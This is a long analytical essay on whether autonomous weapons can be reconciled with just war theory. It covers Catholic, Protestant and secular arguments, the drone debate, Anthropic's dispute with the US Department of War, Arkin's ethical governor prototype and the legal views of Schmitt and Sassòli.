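# Can autonomous AI weapons be reconciled with just war theory?

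## What just war theory demands, and which weapons are in dispute

Just war theory is a tradition of moral reasoning about when a country may go to war and what its soldiers may do during it. It lies between pacifism, which rules out all war, and realism, which holds that morality does not apply to war. Christian theologians developed most of it between the fifth and seventeenth centuries. Lawyers later incorporated much of it into the Geneva Conventions and the UN Charter, and secular philosophers took it up again in the 1970s. The tradition's newest problem is the autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a human choosing each one. Theologians, philosophers, lawyers and soldiers disagree about whether anyone can use such a weapon justly.

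### The criteria

Theorists divide just war theory into jus ad bellum, which covers when it is right to go to war, and jus in bello, which covers how to fight one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* gives the usual conditions for each. Going to war requires a just cause (the war is an attempt to avert the right kind of injury), a legitimate authority, right intention, a reasonable prospect of success, proportionality between the good the war will do and the harm, and last resort. Conduct in war requires discrimination, proportionality, and necessity (using the least harmful means that will achieve the goal).

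Most of the argument over autonomous weapons is about discrimination, proportionality and right intention. Discrimination, which lawyers call distinction, is the duty to attack only combatants and military objects. It can permit an attack that also kills civilians, provided nobody aimed at them. Proportionality, in the conduct of war, is the duty not to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the expected military gain. Right intention requires that force be used to achieve a just peace, not out of hatred, revenge or greed.

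Suppose an army is defending its own country, and an enemy mortar crew in a farmyard is shelling a road full of refugees. A family is hiding in the farmhouse cellar. Discrimination requires the defending commander to find out who is who and to aim only at the crew. Proportionality requires her to judge whether the family's likely deaths would be excessive compared with the good of silencing the mortar. They may not be while shells are landing among hundreds of people, but they almost certainly are if the crew has run out of ammunition and is packing up. Right intention concerns why she fires. She may order the strike to stop the shelling, or she may use the shelling as an excuse to punish the village for sheltering the men who killed her brother. The bomb and the deaths would be the same either way, so an investigator could learn a good deal from the site about whether she met the first two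 duties, but almost nothing about the third.

Right intention comes from Augustine, the North African bishop who died in 430. The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas made it one of his three conditions for a just war, alongside sovereign authority and just cause. In *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas quotes Augustine's letter to Boniface, a Roman general: "we go to war that we may have peace." Aquinas held that a wicked intention could make a war unlawful even if it had a proper authority and a good cause. His examples, taken from Augustine, include the thirst for vengeance and the lust for power, as Braun recounts in *Limited Force and the Fight for the Just War Tradition*. Philosophers now tend to give the condition less weight. The Stanford entry treats only proportionality and necessity as strictly indispensable, on the ground that a war that fails every other test might still be the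 least awful option available.

Writers also disagree about whose intention counts. On one reading, the condition binds only the rulers who take a country to war. It belongs to the jus ad bellum list, and McMahan (2012), in *War*, quotes Augustine's remark that a soldier under orders "is but the sword in the hand of him who uses it." On the other, it also applies to each soldier. Braun notes that classical writers looked for intention in how belligerents fought as well as in their war aims, and Augustine advised Boniface, a man in the field, to be peaceful even in warring. A weapon without a mind raises no new difficulty under this condition if only the ruler's intention matters, but it may if every soldier's does.

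### Catholic, Protestant and secular versions

John Paul II promulgated the Catechism, the official text of Catholic teaching, in 1992. Just Security's *A Primer on Just War Theory and the Iran War* sets out its four conditions for defensive war: the aggressor's damage must be lasting, grave and certain; other means must be impractical or ineffective; there must be serious prospects of success; and the fighting must not produce evils graver than the one it removes. The teaching presumes against war, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to fight. Braun reports that the historian James Turner Johnson does not welcome this presumption and sees it as a break with an older one against injustice, under which rulers sometimes had a duty to take up arms. The popes have continued to move away from Johnson's view, and Leo XIV has called just war theory "outdated".

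Protestants have no common authority that could issue such a text, and their accounts vary more. The Episcopal Church's *Military Chaplains Just War Education Project* faults Luther for leaving love for the enemy out of his account of right intention, and for saying little about restraint once the fighting starts. Calvin returned to the earlier emphases and grounded the state's power to coerce in natural law, the moral law that reason can discover without scripture. *The morality of drone warfare* (Stiltner, 2016) singles out the Lutheran theologian Daniel Bell among recent writers. Bell wants Christians to treat just war more as a discipline for the church than as a policy tool for the state.

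The American political philosopher Michael Walzer gave the secular branch its present shape in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). His position stays close to international law. Civilians are immune from deliberate attack, while soldiers on both sides may kill one another whatever they are fighting for, a principle known as the moral equality of combatants. His revisionist critics, of whom Jeff McMahan is the best known, reject that equality and hold that the ordinary morality of self-defence applies in war too. A robber who shoots at a guard does not gain a right to do so because the guard is shooting back, and likewise soldiers who fight for an unjust cause have, with rare exceptions, no legitimate targets. Braun points out that this view is not entirely new, since the sixteenth-century theologian Francisco de Vitoria, whom McMahan quotes, held that soldiers must not fight in a patently unjust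 war. If the revisionists are right, a weapon used by an aggressor could not discriminate properly however good its sensors were, because even the enemy soldiers it correctly identified would, with rare exceptions, not be legitimate targets.

### Three systems that people confuse

Newspapers use "drone" and "AI weapon" for very different things. What separates them is who chooses the target and who decides to fire.

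| Kind | Who chooses the target | Who decides to fire | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | A human | A human, often thousands of kilometres away | MQ-9 Reaper |
| Decision-support system | Software proposes; a human approves or rejects | A human | Maven Smart System |
| Autonomous weapon | The weapon, within limits that humans have set | The weapon | Phalanx |

The Reaper is the American aircraft that succeeded the Predator. The Maven Smart System is software that helps US forces find possible targets in imagery and other intelligence. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun on American and British warships that, in automatic mode, detects an incoming missile and shoots at it without waiting for an order. Armed forces are using all three kinds in 2026.

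Engineers and lawyers often describe the same differences in terms of a loop. An operator in the loop makes each decision to fire, an operator on the loop stands by and can override the weapon, and a weapon out of the loop has no operator after launch (Leveringhaus 2022, *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*). Leveringhaus also distinguishes automated systems from autonomous ones, which respond more flexibly to their surroundings and are therefore harder to predict. Some philosophers would on this basis call Phalanx merely automated, but Leveringhaus concedes that the boundary is fluid, and the gun does select and attack targets without a human choosing each one.

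Whether an aircraft is an autonomous weapon depends on its software. A Reaper crew can work from a list of targets that software has drawn up, and with other software the same aircraft might attack on its own. Some autonomous weapons are also more controversial than others. Few people object to a gun that shoots down missiles over open water. The serious dispute is over weapons that would search for human beings. Leveringhaus doubted in 2022 that armies would want such weapons, because he found it hard to see how a machine could ever tell a combatant from a civilian. He expected militaries to prefer targets such as tanks and submarines, which are easier to identify.

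### The argument over drones

Philosophers argued over many of the same issues a decade earlier, when the subject was armed drones. The United States was then using Predator and Reaper drones against suspected terrorists, often far from any battlefield. According to estimates Stiltner gives, covert strikes had killed between 2,000 and 4,000 people in Pakistan and several hundred in Yemen by 2016.

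Bradley Strawser, a philosopher who taught at the US Naval Postgraduate School, made the best-known case for using drones in a 2010 paper, "Moral Predators". It rests on his principle of unnecessary risk, which Olsthoorn (2022) quotes in full in *Killing from a Safe Distance*. If X orders Y to achieve a good goal, X must, other things being equal, choose a means that does not violate justice, make the world worse, or put Y in mortal danger, unless the danger helps to achieve the goal in a way that no safer method could. Drones take the crew out of danger, so on this principle commanders have a duty to use them where the mission is just and the drone does not hamper the crew in acting justly. According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014), Strawser regarded the drone as one more step in a long history of moving warriors away from their foes.

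The argument implies a duty to use drones only if the campaign is just and their use would not make the world worse. Most of the replies focus on these conditions.

One reply is that killing without risk makes war easier to start. The peace scholar David Cortright, in *Reply to Wittes and Singh* (2012), at Cato Unbound, accepted that keeping soldiers safe is good but worried that cheap, riskless force would weaken the moral and political restraints on using force at all. Anderson (2011), in *A Tension Between Efficiencies of Jus in Bello and Jus Ad Bellum*, framed the problem as a conflict between the theory's two halves, which govern conduct in war and the resort to war. If drones reduce civilian deaths, they improve conduct in war, but critics answer that the same gain removes a reason not to resort to force. McMahan describes an older version of this problem from the nineteenth century,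 when statesmen treated going to war as a sovereign's free choice while lawyers worked to make its conduct milder. He thinks it arguable that this combination helped to bring on the First World War.

Sparrow, in *The Ethical Challenges of Military Robots*, believed that the effect had already appeared in the Predator strikes in Pakistan and northern Africa. That is plausible but hard to confirm, because nobody can observe what the United States would have done without the Predator. It might have done nothing, sent commandos, or bombed from manned aircraft. Olsthoorn points out that judgments about civilian deaths from drones depend heavily on the alternative considered. A drone may well kill fewer civilians than a manned aircraft would in the same circumstances, because it can fly lower and slower and its crew can look for longer, but it kills more than if there were no attack at all.

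The other main reply is that riskless killing turns war into the hunting of named individuals. Sparrow reports an argument by the Yale philosopher Paul Kahn that soldiers may kill enemy soldiers because each side threatens the other, so a side that faces no threat should follow the stricter rules that bind police. Sparrow was only partly persuaded, because the laws of war let soldiers attack a sleeping enemy, who threatens nobody at that moment, so threat alone cannot explain why soldiers may kill. Walzer's *Targeted Killing and Drone Warfare*, in Dissent, argues that targeted killing in wartime is defensible under tough constraints, but warns that the technology is so convenient that its users would relax them. His main evidence was a newspaper report that the Obama administration counted all males of military age in a strike zone as combatants. Such a rule lowers the reported number of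 civilian deaths without changing who is killed. In a later essay, Walzer added that the constraints had been relaxed by presidential decision, without public debate.

Walzer's general theory contains a further, weaker objection. He had long held that soldiers show they mean to spare civilians by accepting some risk to themselves. He had in mind cases like NATO's 1999 war over Kosovo, which killed about 500 civilians and no one on NATO's side. Flying lower would have put pilots in more danger but made their strikes more accurate. A drone crew, however, can often get that accuracy without the danger. Olsthoorn seems right to answer that sending up a pilot in that case would raise the risk to everyone, including villagers, to prove the pilot's valour.

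Kenneth Himes, a Franciscan theologian who taught at Boston College, proposed restrictions on armed drones but no ban. In *Drones and the Ethics of Targeted Killing* (2015), he wrote that "the real issue is not drones, but the killing of militant terrorists", some of them only suspects, by criteria the public did not know. He agreed with a 2006 ruling of Israel's High Court that targeted killing can have a place in counterterrorism, and concluded, in Stiltner's account, that one should neither always permit it nor always oppose it. He wanted an end to signature strikes, in which people are killed only because their behaviour looks suspicious, and an independent commission to review the killings. Massaro points out in a 2016 review of the book that Himes also applied older just war criteria. Himes demanded scrutiny of the motives of those who order strikes, including retribution, and warned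 against using drones where capture was possible, which is the condition of last resort.

### From drones to autonomous weapons

*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, applies Strawser's argument to autonomous weapons almost unchanged. It defends a duty to deploy them once they comply with the laws of war as well as human-controlled systems, including drones, do on average. The argument is weaker for autonomous weapons because a drone already takes its crew out of mortal danger, so where a drone could do the job, autonomy removes little further risk of death. The post therefore appeals to moral and psychological risk as well. Those harms are real (Olsthoorn notes that drone pilots can suffer post-traumatic stress and moral injury), but sparing an operator distress is a smaller good than saving a life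 and is more easily outweighed.

The fear of easier wars also carried over and, if anything, grew. Sparrow expected an arms race towards autonomy because a weapon that needs no radio link to a controller is harder to stop. He also feared that such weapons, patrolling near a rival's borders, could start a war that no government had chosen.

Sparrow judged the two technologies differently. He thought using the Predator was often obligatory when the alternative was to endanger a soldier, because a person still decided to fire, did the killing with the device, and was responsible for it. He expected the balance to shift for fully autonomous weapons, except in narrow tasks such as returning fire against enemy guns. An army decides to release a machine to destroy tanks, but Leveringhaus observes that it will find it hard to predict which tank the machine will attack, or where and when. Himes's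 commission could ask an official why a particular man was on the list, but with an autonomous weapon it could ask only why someone had released it there and under what instructions. Many opponents underestimate how hard it is to show that this difference matters morally. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins concede in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter to the ethics of a soldier's death that he was killed by a machine rather than by another soldier.

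## The Christian case against letting machines decide to kill, and where Christians disagree

The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, argues that it matters whether a person or a machine chose to kill a soldier, because a decision to kill calls for moral judgment and only a person has moral judgment. Its diplomats have made much the same argument since 2013 at the talks on autonomous weapons that states hold in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

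### The Holy See at the UN, 2013 to 2026

The argument began in a speech mostly about drones, *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones* (Tomasi, 2013). Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, then the Holy See's representative in Geneva, objected that an automated system depends on its programming and has no inborn sense of right and wrong. He did not think that a human operator was a sufficient safeguard either, and warned that the human element can still be lost unless operators have training, good information and enough time to think. That warning applies equally to decision-support systems, which can propose targets faster than an officer can consider them.

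Six months later, Tomasi considered machines programmed to obey the laws of war. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had proposed an "ethical governor", software that would stop a weapon from breaking those laws. In the speech printed in Vatican Radio's *Archb. Tomasi* (2014), the archbishop said that such machines could not replace humans in decisions over life and death, even if the software worked, because these decisions call for compassion and insight, which are "neither replaceable nor programmable". He admitted that soldiers apply these qualities imperfectly in combat. But he cited studies suggesting that people are innately averse to killing, and thought that this aversion sometimes leads soldiers to show mercy.

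Tomasi also said that weighing military gain against human suffering cannot be reduced to programming. This is a claim about what software can do, and a good enough machine could prove it wrong. His claim about compassion concerns what ought to lie behind a killing, so no test result could disprove it. Later Catholic statements have often made both claims together, and it is easy to mistakenly treat evidence for one as evidence for the other.

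Tomasi's successors kept his argument and pressed for a ban. In November 2018, Archbishop Ivan Jurkovic asked the CCW's members to prohibit the weapons before they became "the reality of tomorrow's warfare" (Catholic News Agency, *Holy See renews appeal to ban killer robots*, 2018). In March 2024, Archbishop Ettore Balestrero told a group of government experts that machines are "objects and not subjects" and cannot answer for what they do (Merlo, *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons*, 2024).

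That August, Balestrero (2024), in *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero*, called for a binding treaty and, until states agree on one, an immediate moratorium on developing and using the weapons. He also borrowed Pope Francis's distinction between choices and decisions. A machine makes a choice when its algorithm selects one output over another, but a decision requires practical evaluation. An ethical decision takes account of the outcome, the values at stake and the duties that follow from those values. On this account, machines do not make decisions, so they cannot make a bad decision to kill.

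In October 2025, the Holy See (2025) told a UN meeting in New York that landmines are incompatible with humanity and law because anyone can set them off, especially innocent civilians, and that the same concern applies to every weapon without meaningful human control. The comparison only partly holds. A mine does kill without a human choosing the victim, but the usual complaint is that it cannot tell a child from a soldier, and an autonomous weapon with good enough sensors might be able to. Monsignor Daniel Pacho returned to the older argument at the UN's Conference on Disarmament in February 2026. He said that when autonomous weapons become the combatants, human moral judgment disappears and "the burden of responsibility" goes with it (reported in Crux, 2026).

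The Holy See made its most detailed demand in November 2026, in a position paper submitted to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference. Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes its call for a moratorium on all lethal autonomous weapons and a ban on any that select people as targets or are likely to kill or injure people by accident. The Holy See wants other autonomous weapons regulated, according to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026). It also warned that opposing sides' algorithms might react to each other in unforeseen ways and escalate a conflict before anyone could stop it.

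This division allows a gun like Phalanx to fire at missiles over open water. But the rule about accidental casualties is stricter than just war theory's test of proportionality. The commander in the earlier example could justly shell the mortar crew while a family hid in the cellar, yet the Holy See's rule would forbid her to send an autonomous weapon instead, even one less likely than her shells to hurt the family.

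### What Leo XIV adds in Magnifica Humanitas

In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV gave the diplomats' position the authority of formal teaching in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical, a papal letter that sets out Church teaching (Leo XIV, 2026). Starting at paragraph 197, he argues that as autonomous weapons become easier to deploy, war becomes more "feasible" and less subject to human control. In his view, this violates the principle that armed force is a last resort in legitimate self-defence. He concludes that military AI must be subject to "the most rigorous ethical constraints".

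The argument is weaker than it sounds, because last resort is a condition on the decision to go to war. A country that has been invaded and has tried everything else meets it, whatever weapons it uses. Weapons that make war easier to wage tempt governments to skip the alternatives, which is a good reason to control them by treaty but does not make every use of them unjust. The objection also isn't specific to autonomy, since Cortright made the same one about drones.

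Leo goes further in paragraph 198, where he writes that AI makes conflict quicker and more impersonal, ultimately "reducing victims to data". The US bishops' conference (USCCB) quotes this passage in its summary. Leo then says that nobody may entrust lethal or other irreversible decisions to artificial systems, a prohibition that *A Catholic Security Scholar’s Case for Responsible Military AI* (Albert, 2026) quotes. "No algorithm can make war morally acceptable," he adds. In paragraph 199 he asks for concrete criteria in place of a generic ethics. One is that those who select targets must not confuse combatants with non-combatants or ignore the effect on defenceless people. *Did Pope Leo actually reject just war theory?* (Winright, 2026) identifies this criterion as the old principle of discrimination.

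Pope Leo wants developers to instil "values and sound judgment" in AI systems as far as possible, but he denies that this training turns a system into someone who can answer for a death. "Machines are tools, not persons," he said in an October 2026 address, covered in Silverman's *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (2026). He argued that granting AI legal personhood would obscure human responsibility and leave victims facing "a faceless entity". In the same address he urged the states about to meet in Geneva to take concrete steps towards a ban.

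### The scholars' brief and Anthropic's objection

Two months before the encyclical came out, a group of American academics put a stricter version of the Catholic argument before a US court. The case concerned Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of War in 2025, as the theologian Charles Camosy recounts in The Catholic University of America's *Moral Agents*. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic agreed, except for lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The department then issued a notice against the company under a law on supply-chain security, and Anthropic asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

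Fourteen scholars, including Camosy, filed a brief in support of Anthropic in March 2026 under the name Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026). They argue that jus in bello requires human judgment. For any violent act to be just, a person must make "a particular judgment" that the force is proportionate to a legitimate military goal, and another that it respects the immunity of non-combatants. Both are prudential judgments, which require practical wisdom about the case at hand, and the scholars deny that pattern matching can replace that wisdom. A weapon that selects and engages targets without meaningful human oversight involves no such judgment, so they conclude that it fails the conditions of jus in bello "by definition". They say they would reject it even if it were shown to be perfectly reliable.

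Anthropic's objection depends on the current state of the technology. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". The scholars agree, and point to the self-driving car company Waymo, which expects its cars to be at least ten times safer than human drivers. But they call their own position the "more strident" one. The Department of War could in principle answer Anthropic with test results, while the scholars would have to go on opposing the weapons even if tests showed that the weapons killed far fewer civilians than human soldiers do.

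The scholars' argument therefore depends on their premise about judgment, but it is not clear what a human must judge. Suppose a commander learns that enemy tanks are crossing a stretch of desert, and scouts confirm that there are no civilians in the area. She releases a weapon that, for the next twenty minutes, will attack only tanks inside a ten-kilometre square. She has judged that the targets of this particular attack are military and that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive, but she has not judged each tank. A gunner who shells a wood full of enemy infantry does not judge each man in it either, and the just war tradition has never treated artillery as unjust by definition. If the scholars require a human to judge every target, they condemn the gunner too, but if they require a judgment only about every attack, the commander has made it.

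The scholars could reply that she is exercising meaningful oversight, so her weapon is not the kind they oppose. Their argument would then still hold, but it would apply to fewer weapons. Since her weapon is still autonomous, they would have to allow that armies can use some autonomous weapons justly.

The argument becomes stronger again when a weapon operates over a larger area and for longer. Aquinas held that prudence requires knowledge of particular circumstances as well as general principles. A commander who releases a weapon over a whole province for a month knows almost nothing about the circumstances in which it will fire. Refugees may arrive in the second week, or a unit may be trying to surrender. Her order is closer to a policy about whom to kill than to a judgment about any particular killing. The scholars seem right about the province but wrong about the desert, and most weapons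 that armies might want fall between these cases.

### The secular argument from dignity

Several secular writers have reached a similar conclusion without appealing to prudence. Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer and then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that a human must make the decision to use lethal force and so feel the weight of each life lost. Machines lack both morality and mortality, he wrote, and should not have the power of life and death over people. A year earlier, the philosopher Peter Asaro had made a due process argument in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems*. In his view, a killing is arbitrary unless someone capable of weighing the reasons has considered whether this case justifies it, which a machine does not do when it matches sensor readings to a profile.

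The obvious objection is that an infantryman killed by artillery twenty kilometres away, fired by a crew who never saw him, has received no more consideration than one killed by a robot. Yet few people think that the crew violated his dignity. The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey, herself a critic of autonomous weapons, concluded in 2019 that their opponents should not rely on dignity alone.

Defenders of the argument can answer that a shell at least lands where a person aimed it. Sparrow examined this answer in *Robots and Respect* (2016), starting from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that even in war an attacker must relate to the enemy as a person. If the robot itself does the killing, there is no such relation, because a robot cannot relate to anyone. But if soldiers are killing by means of the robot, the relation holds between them and their victim, as it does with a shell. Sparrow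 conceded that on this second view convention largely determines what respect requires, roughly as it determines what counts as mistreating a corpse. He thought the convention was still enough to justify a ban.

His concession also creates a problem for the Catholic argument. If machines are tools, as Leo insists, then a robot never decides to kill anyone. The person who sent it does, and she may think about her victims as much or as little as a gunner would. Balestrero's distinction gives the Holy See a better argument, that nobody has made a decision that somebody should have made. This argument is much stronger against the month-long release over a province than against the attack in the desert. It also makes what the human knows at launch matter more than the machine's nature.

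### Whether just war theory is "outdated"

All of these arguments use the criteria of just war theory, but paragraph 192 of *Magnifica Humanitas* appears to discard them. Leo writes that the theory "is now outdated", though "without prejudice to the right to self-defense in the strictest sense". He argues that people have too often used it to justify any kind of war, and that humanity has better tools, such as dialogue, diplomacy and forgiveness. In a footnote he cites the Catechism's conditions for legitimate defence and warns against reading them so broadly that they excuse preventive attacks. Shortly afterwards he told journalists that the theory came from centuries when people could not imagine the destructive power of modern weapons. If he meant to abolish the criteria, he would remove the premise of the fourteen scholars' brief and the basis for his own argument from last resort.

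Winright, a moral theologian at Maynooth in Ireland and a former law enforcement officer, does not think Pope Leo has rejected just war theory. He argues that Leo upholds the right to legitimate defence and therefore the conditions the Catechism attaches to it, which it describes as the traditional elements of just war doctrine. He also cites the philosopher Gregory Reichberg, who noticed that Leo himself appeals to the just war criteria of last resort, discrimination, and proportionality in responding to aggression. Winright does not think governments' abuse of the theory is an argument against it, and he quotes the Jesuit John Courtney Murray, who observed that the Ten Commandments do not lose their force when people break them. The Protestant ethicist Justin Bronson Barringer, a pacifist, had asked on social media whether the pope had just made Catholics pacifists too. Winright thinks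 he had not, and places Leo among those who oppose war in principle but accept limited force to protect the vulnerable.

He is persuasive about the criteria but barely explains why Leo called the theory "outdated". Leo evidently meant the word seriously, since Cardinal Michael Czerny was still telling an audience in Sofia in November 2026, according to InfoVaticana, that the pope considers the theory superseded. Leo probably no longer wants governments to use the theory to certify their wars, but keeps its tests as limits on self-defence. The Holy See's diplomats avoided the issue in Geneva that same week and argued from humanitarian law.

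Robert Maginnis, a retired US Army officer at the Family Research Council, an evangelical lobby group, read paragraph 192 as a real repudiation and attacked it. In The Washington Stand's *Pope Leo Is Wrong about Just War* (2026), he argues that every just war criterion began as a restraint on rulers and that criteria that are abused should be applied more strictly, just as nobody abolishes contract law because people breach contracts. His best example is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. Christians across denominations used the criteria to ask whether diplomacy was exhausted and whether the president had proper authority, and Maginnis doubts that they could have held the government to account otherwise. He is less convincing when he says that the Allied response to Nazi Germany met every criterion, because the Allies had a just cause but bombed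 cities full of civilians.

Maginnis agrees with the pope about the weapons themselves. He writes that humans, unlike machines, bear the image of God, and that no algorithm faces a court-martial when it misidentifies a civilian. He adds that autonomous systems make it harder to tell who in the chain of command is accountable, which makes the old condition of legitimate authority more important. The dispute over paragraph 192 therefore has little bearing on whether a machine may decide to kill.

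An evangelical columnist in Christianity Today does not share his confidence in the tradition as a restraint. The columnist doubts that human norms can safeguard military AI at all, because the Pentagon officials who would have to apply them are as prone to sin as everyone else.

### Albert's case for military AI

The disagreement with larger practical consequences is about AI that leaves the final decision to a person. Craig Albert, a Catholic who directs graduate programmes in security studies at Augusta University in Georgia, accepts that armies should not use fully autonomous weapons. But he defends decision-support systems and other military AI, which he thinks could identify targets better, notice when civilians move close to a target, and allow smaller strikes. He concedes that there is not enough evidence that these systems reduce harm, and that the wars in Gaza and Iran support Pope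 Leo's fears. His main reason for going ahead is that authoritarian rivals will do so anyway. If democracies abstain, he argues, the innocent people whom Leo wants to protect will suffer.

*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), a paper from a US defence institute in Hawaii, supports part of this. It argues that restraint can itself be ethically harmful when leaders accept harm they could have foreseen and avoided in order to keep their hands clean. But it also rejects the idea that ethical conduct in war amounts to technical compliance, which is close to what Tomasi said about the ethical governor.

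Albert's conditions are meaningful human control, auditing and accountability, rigorous testing, legal review and democratic oversight. He wants them all written into law, and he wants Congress to cut off money to systems that fail. Maginnis cites the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, as a sign that the military takes the danger seriously. Albert points out that the directive never defines "appropriate". He also worries about officers who approve strikes mechanically under time pressure, and about a revised targeting doctrine that envisions systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them.

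Albert does not explain why his argument from rivals should stop at full autonomy. If an enemy's machines can fire faster than any officer can approve a target, the reasoning that led him to accept AI assistance would also lead a democracy to remove the officer. Tomasi answered this reasoning in 2014 by rejecting the thought that "if we don't develop this technology, someone else will". From crossbows to drones, he said, new weapons have given their inventors only a temporary advantage, and others would find autonomous ones easy to copy. That is a sound reason to want a treaty that binds everyone, but it is less useful to a government whose rivals refuse to sign.

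## The case that machines could spare more civilians, and the evidence

Besides competition with rivals, another reason to build autonomous weapons is that they could kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. Ronald Arkin, the Georgia Tech roboticist whose "ethical governor" Archbishop Tomasi rejected, expects that they will. If he is right, anyone who would refuse even a perfectly reliable machine has to explain why some civilians should die so that a human can make the decision.

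### Arkin's argument from human failure

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin is convinced that machines "can perform more ethically than human soldiers are capable of performing", though he does not expect them to behave perfectly. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car speeding towards him has seconds to decide whether it carries a bomb, and he may die if he waits to find out. A robot can wait, because the army loses only equipment if the car explodes. If the driver is a father whose brakes have failed, he lives. This argument for using robots to protect strangers differs from Strawser's case for drones, which was that they protect their crews.

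Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors than soldiers, and to combine reports from many sources faster than people can. A robot working alongside soldiers could report their crimes, which might deter some. Robots could also avoid scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress notice only what fits their expectations. Arkin gives the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people.

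The argument from self-preservation supports remote control as much as autonomy, since a robot's distant operator can also wait without personal risk. But safety does not guarantee good judgment. In August 2021, an American drone crew that was in no danger killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children, after analysts had spent hours interpreting an aid worker's errands as preparations for a bombing. In a review, the Air Force blamed confirmation bias, among other failures, so Arkin's point about scenario fulfilment fits this case better than his point about fear.

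Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is a 2006 survey by an Army mental health team in Iraq. About 10% of soldiers and Marines said they had mistreated non-combatants, and those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. Well over a third would have allowed torture in some circumstances, and 17% thought troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. By his account, 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would not commit to reporting a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

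These answers are disturbing, but they are little evidence of unlawful killing. Wood (2007) reports in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* that mistreatment meant stealing from non-combatants, damaging property unnecessarily, or hitting or kicking someone. Gale Pollock, the Army's acting surgeon general, told reporters that good leadership had kept troops from acting on their worst thoughts. That may be true of most troops, but one in ten had acted on those thoughts.

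Armies can also improve their soldiers. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, studied a brigade in Iraq whose leaders held discussions of 60 to 90 minutes with their troops, using clips from films such as *Platoon*. Before the training, 13.6% of the 397 soldiers surveyed reported damaging property unnecessarily. Three months afterwards, 5.0% of 421 did. The share who would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36% to 59%. The study had no untrained comparison group, and some soldiers may simply have learned which answers their officers wanted. Even so, Arkin compares a future machine with soldiers as they were in 2006. A fairer comparison would be with soldiers whose army had worked as hard on their conduct as engineers had on the machine's. (The two sources also disagree about the 2006 survey.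 Warner and colleagues give 44% as the share of soldiers willing to report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person, while Arkin's figure implies 55%.)

### How the ethical governor would check a strike

Arkin's laboratory built a prototype of the governor in simulation in the late 2000s. It stood between the software that proposed an attack and the weapon that would carry it out, and worked in five steps:

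1. Recognition software labels a possible target, for instance as an enemy convoy, and attaches a number for how certain the label is. If the number falls below a threshold that humans set before the mission, the robot may not fire, though it can try to get a better look.
2. The governor turns the robot's information into simple statements, such as that the target is inside the permitted zone or close to a hospital.
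3. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and from the mission's own rules of engagement. Any violation blocks the attack.
4. It looks for an instruction that positively requires an attack on this kind of target. Without one, the robot holds its fire even if nothing forbids the attack.
5. It tries out the available weapons and release points, estimates the deaths and damage from each, and looks for the least harmful way to destroy the target. If even that would cause too much harm for a target of this importance, it blocks the attack.

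For the last step, the prototype used a table that ranked targets from 1 to 5. The table permitted no civilian harm in attacks on level 1 targets and a high amount in attacks on level 5 targets. Arkin's team made up these values for the demonstration.

In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but could kill the people in the taxi.

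In this design, humans wrote the rules, drew the zones, set the certainty threshold, ranked the targets and decided how much harm each rank could justify. Someone also had to authorise lethal force and accept responsibility for it. Arkin does not claim that the design produces an artificial moral agent, an idea that Pope Leo rejects. A bigger weakness is that both simulations skipped the hardest step by starting with a target that the software had already identified correctly. Arkin lists distinguishing combatants from non-combatants among the "daunting problems remaining".

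The work that followed was mostly civilian or experimental. In a collection from UNODA (2017), the UN's disarmament office, Arkin describes a governor for a small humanoid robot that intervenes when relations between a Parkinson's patient and a caregiver deteriorate. He also describes a US Naval Postgraduate School project that keeps underwater search vehicles out of forbidden areas. None of his examples was an armed robot tested in the field, and he thought battlefield use was "likely a decade or two away". The prototype now looks dated because it used hand-written logic, whereas modern recognition software learns from examples. The makers of such software often cannot explain why it labelled a particular man a combatant. Engineers could still put a rule-based check between the software and the trigger, but the check would rely on the software's labels, including the wrong ones.

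### The lawyers' dispute

Michael Schmitt, an American specialist in the law of war, argued in 2013 that the law does not forbid autonomous weapons as such. Even a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians may be lawful where there are no civilians, as in a tank battle in a remote desert or a fight between warships far out at sea. Marco Sassòli, a law professor in Geneva, reached a similar conclusion in 2014. He added that a robot cannot hate or panic, and that it can delay firing until the last moment. Both men held that lawful use depends on the setting and on what the weapon can do there.

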